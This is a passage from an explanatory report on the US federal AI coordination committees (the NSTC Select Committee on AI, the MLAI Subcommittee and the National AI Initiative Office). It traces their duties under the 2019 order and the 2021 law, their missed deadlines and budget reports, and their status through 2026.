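On education, the annual report mentions that the Select Committee was advising the National Council for the American Worker, a separate and continuing duty under the order. This does not show whether the NSTC's education committee received the Select Committee's recommendations by May 2019. Such advice could easily have passed between the two committees without becoming public.

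OMB missed deadlines too. It was supposed to ask the public by 12 May 2019 which federal data would help AI research, but did not do so until July. Its final guidance on regulating AI was due by 10 August 2019, but the White House did not publish even a draft until January 2020. This delay held up other agencies, because the Trump administration had given regulators 180 days from the guidance to submit their own plans.

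The most systematic outside check was Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (20 December 2022), which assessed the 2019 order, a second executive order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act. Between late October and mid-November 2022, the researchers looked for public evidence that officials had carried out 45 requirements. They could verify fewer than 40 percent and concluded that implementation across the government was weak and inconsistent.

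The figure raises concerns about the whole strategy, but it does not measure the Select Committee's performance, because it combines three sets of requirements, many of which fell to individual agencies. It also depends on what officials made public, so private advice to another committee would be hard to verify even if it arrived on time. The lack of public evidence was itself a problem, because Congress and outside researchers could not easily tell whether a task was unfinished or its results were unpublished.

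The Select Committee and its subcommittee were directly responsible for the late cloud report and the three task forces that left no public record. OMB was responsible for the delay in its regulatory guidance, and individual agencies were responsible for any plans they failed to submit after receiving that guidance. The Select Committee had reason to follow up on all of this work because it had a duty to coordinate the initiative, but it had no power to compel others to complete it.

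## The 2021 law and what became of the committees

Until 2021 the Select Committee's duties came from a charter and an executive order, which the White House could rewrite at any time. The 2021 law made coordinating federal AI research a statutory duty. It also added requirements for a research plan with a deadline, a yearly budget proposal and a yearly report to Congress.

### What the law requires

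The law, now part of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the OSTP director to "establish or designate" an interagency committee through the NSTC, without naming the Select Committee. It sets out who chairs the interagency committee and what it must do. Most of these duties go further than those in the 2018 charter.

| Subject | 2018 charter | 2021 law |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | OSTP, NSF and DARPA | The OSTP director and one official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, rotating every year |
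| Members | Six reserved seats for agencies and four for the president's staff | Any agency whose head agrees with the OSTP director that it should take part |
| Research plan | Identify shared priorities and recommend options | A strategic plan with goals, priorities and metrics by 1 January 2023, updated at least every three years |
| Budget | Recommend research priorities | Propose a joint budget to OMB every year |
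| Reporting | No duty to report to Congress | A spending report to 15 congressional committees within 90 days of each budget request |

DARPA was no longer one of the chairs, and the second chair now had to come from one of three civilian bodies. The Defense Department could still be a member, and the yearly report had to include spending by it and five other departments and agencies.

The budget duty could have changed the most. Under the 2019 order, agencies explained their AI spending after the president had sent a budget request to Congress. The law has the committee propose a balance of funding across the agencies as part of that request, while OMB can still change the request, though OMB does not have to accept the proposal. In January 2021 the White House called the duty an "annual AI budget rollup", which suggests officials expected to add up the agencies' figures rather than negotiate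 them.

Congress also gave outsiders a more regular role. The 2018 charter had merely allowed the Select Committee to take advice from private groups. The law created a National AI Advisory Committee, with members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. The advisory committee's subjects include the balance of funding, the treatment of safety and ethics, and progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities). The interagency committee must consider its recommendations. The change answered some of the complaints about public input in 2018, although it did not open the agencies' meetings.

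### How the Select Committee took on the role

In January 2021, within two weeks of the law taking effect, the Trump White House announced that the Select Committee was "being expanded and made permanent" as the law's senior interagency body. The White House did not say which agencies would join.

"Permanent" was too strong. Congress required a committee of this kind, but a later OSTP director could designate a different one.

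The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists the Select Committee's new leadership. OSTP director Arati Prabhakar was the chair, and the three "rotating co-chairs" were Laurie Locascio of the Commerce Department, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan and Geraldine Richmond of the Energy Department. DARPA is missing from the list, as the law implied. The plan does not list the ordinary members, so it does not show how far the committee expanded.

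The committee's stated purpose had also widened. The 2018 charter dealt mainly with research, while the 2023 description covers national and international policy matters that cut across agencies.

### Parker's two roles

OSTP opened the Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021). This was eight days before President Biden took office. The law gives the office's director four duties:

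- provide technical and administrative support to the interagency committee and the advisory committee;
- act as the point of contact on federal AI work for agencies, companies, universities, state governments and others;
- hold regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organisations;
- help agencies across the government use the technology and expertise that come out of the programme.

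ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021) reported that the Select Committee would oversee the office. As the office's founding director, Parker ran the Select Committee's support staff while co-chairing the MLAI Subcommittee.

Holding both posts, Parker could help prepare a question for the Select Committee, take the resulting task to the MLAI Subcommittee and have the same staff follow it up with the agencies. As the official contact for outsiders, Parker could also take a university's or company's problem directly to the people able to act on it. The duties of the two posts made this possible, but it is unclear how often Parker did either.

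The MLAI and NITRD Subcommittees jointly issued the first annual report under the law, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). The title includes the Initiative Office's abbreviation, NAIIO. Parker led that office and co-chaired one of the two subcommittees.

Neither post gave Parker control over another agency's money, and under the law, the Initiative Office was expected to borrow staff from agencies. Every year the OSTP director had to estimate the office's costs and send Congress a summary of what each agency had agreed to contribute.

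Parker also worked on access to computing, which OSTP had hoped to improve since at least 2019. The 2021 law set up a task force to study a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers computing power and data. In *Natl AI Research Resource Task Force*, Parker and Gianchandani (2021) presented the idea to users of high-performance computers that September. Their slides also covered the national AI research institutes, university-based hubs that each received $20 million over five years.

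The task force finished its report in January 2023, after Parker had left. NSF opened a two-year pilot of the resource in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and more than 25 outside organisations, according to the House Science Committee's *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024). Researchers without a large computer of their own could now apply to use a government one. The Energy Department had planned to retire its Summit supercomputer at the end of 2023 but kept it running until October 2024 to support the pilot.

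In public, Parker spoke more about the purpose of this cooperation than about how the committees worked. *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities*, published by the engineering society ASME, describes one of her talks. She gave it before April 2022, since the office was still reviewing nominations for the advisory committee. She argued that China had an advantage in the amount of data available to the state, and that democracies could compete by working together, using techniques that protect privacy, to "build up technologies that affirm democracies". She also discussed regulation, which the 2019 plan had left out, and said that thoughtful regulation could encourage innovation by making AI safer and more trustworthy.

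Different people took over the two roles. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) lists Prabhakar as director of the Initiative Office in November 2022, three months after Parker resigned. Prabhakar was already running OSTP and chairing the Select Committee, so the office no longer had a director whose main job was AI. By May 2023 Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior policy adviser, held OSTP's chair on the MLAI Subcommittee.

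The subcommittee changed less. Its four co-chairs still came from the same four agencies, and two of them, Gianchandani and Stephen Binkley of the Energy Department, had been among its leaders in June 2018.

### The 2023 plan

OSTP asked for public comment on a new research plan in February 2022, while Parker was still there. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is dated 23 May 2023, nearly five months after the legal deadline.

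The new plan kept the eight strategies from the 2019 plan and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also updated the first strategy to include measuring and managing the risks of generative AI. Of the 27 people on the writing team, ten came from NIST and none from OSTP, which had supplied two members in 2019.

The 2021 law required metrics, which the earlier plans had lacked. The National Science and Technology Council proposed seven:

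1. spending on AI research;
2. spending on AI education and training, including the number of scholarships and fellowships;
3. the number of programmes that involve more than one agency;
4. spending on a National AI Research Resource;
5. the number and diversity of that resource's users;
6. the number of datasets available through it;
7. the number of federally supported AI testbeds, which are facilities for trying out systems.

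These figures would let Congress see whether agencies were spending more and working together more often, but not whether the research had succeeded. Three of the seven also depended on a research resource that did not yet exist.

The metrics cover some of the subjects listed in the law better than others. Congress wanted to know how agencies would support research on ethics, safety, security and bias, among other matters, but none of the seven metrics measures this work separately. An agency could double its AI spending and do well on the first metric without funding any safety research. The council called the metrics an initial set that it might revise, and planned to use them in progress reports every three years.

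### The annual reports

The yearly reports have continued to appear as supplements to the president's budget, with one for each budget year from 2022 to 2026. NITRD dates the 2022 report to 3 December 2021.

At least two of the reports came out well after the 90-day limit. The White House was already describing its 2023 budget in early April 2022, so that year's report was due by early July. Prabhakar sent it to Congress on 28 November. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) explains the AI spending in a budget that went to Congress on 2 May 2025. The supplement was due at the end of July 2025 and came out in May 2026. By then Congress had received the president's request for the following year and begun work on it.

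The reports list what agencies spent in a past year, expect to spend in the current one and request for the next. This satisfies much of the duty to report, but it does not show that the Select Committee proposed a joint budget to OMB beforehand. Each agency could have settled its own figure with OMB and sent it to NITRD afterwards.

The figures do show that spending grew. According to FedScoop, the first report put civilian AI research at $1.5 billion for 2021 and the request for 2022 at $1.7 billion. The Trump administration aimed to double civilian spending by 2022, which would have meant about $1.95 billion if it was counting from the 2020 total.

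The totals are still hard to compare. The House Science Committee reported that civilian spending rose from $560 million in 2018 to $1.8 billion in 2023. But its table for just seven civilian agencies totals about $2 billion for 2023, perhaps because it includes supplementary funding. The 2026 request of $2.8 billion also covers military agencies, so it cannot be compared directly with the civilian totals.

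### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the government's AI bodies in September 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee, the AI working group and the Initiative Office among ten groups with a role in federal AI. The report still describes the subcommittee as the Select Committee's implementation arm.

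The list is good evidence that the bodies formally existed. GAO relied mainly on laws, charters, websites and other documents, and does not report when any of the groups last met. OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors but commented in writing.

The May 2026 budget supplement gives some reason to doubt that all of them are active. The NITRD Subcommittee produced it alone. The title no longer includes the Initiative Office, though the title for the 2025 budget year still did, and the opening pages name neither the office nor the MLAI Subcommittee. This may only mean that other staff took over the reporting. No known public record shows that the White House closed either body or that either met in 2026.

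The supplement's six priorities for AI research closely follow six of the strategies in the old research plan, from basic research to partnerships. They include work on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. None of them matches the old plan's strategy on ethical, legal and societal questions, and workforce training appears in a separate part of the supplement.

The second Trump administration has organised its AI policy around America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan gave the MLAI Subcommittee one job, recommending minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI models, so the White House evidently still regarded the subcommittee as available for work. There is no public sign of the finished recommendations.

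Responsibility for the Action Plan as a whole went to OSTP. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) records Michael Kratsios, by then OSTP director, telling a House hearing in January 2026 that "my office coordinates the administration's implementation". OSTP has few staff for this. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) put its directly funded staff at the equivalent of 24 full-time employees in 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026, on a budget of about $8 million.

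The MLAI Subcommittee also shares its task of spreading good practice in the government's own use of AI with a newer council of agencies' chief AI officers. Under 2025 guidance, OMB must chair this council, which coordinates how agencies develop and use AI. OMB has more influence over agencies than a subcommittee does because of its role in the budget.

The NSTC itself still has a role in AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, to speed up science with AI and the government's supercomputers and data. The Energy Department leads it, according to the OECD. Under the order, the president's science adviser, Kratsios, coordinates the participating agencies through the NSTC. The NSTC could do this without using the Select Committee.

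### The next plan and the future of the law

The 2021 law's three-year limit required an update to the 2023 plan by May 2026. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), NSF announced a request for public comment on a new research plan in April 2025. Three months later, the Action Plan recommended that OSTP lead the research plan's publication.

No new research plan appears to have come out by late 2026. If none has, the government has missed the law's deadline for a second time, and the 2023 plan remains the latest. The Action Plan is not an obvious substitute, because its subjects range from data centres to export controls. The White House reported receiving more than 10,000 public comments, but those were for the Action Plan, not the research plan.

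In January 2026 the House Science Committee was still gathering material for a bill to reauthorise the 2021 law. The subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, was working on two related measures, one to make the National AI Research Resource permanent and another to give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. It is unclear how far reauthorisation has got since then. According to GAO, the law's requirement to carry out the national AI programme expires in January 2031.
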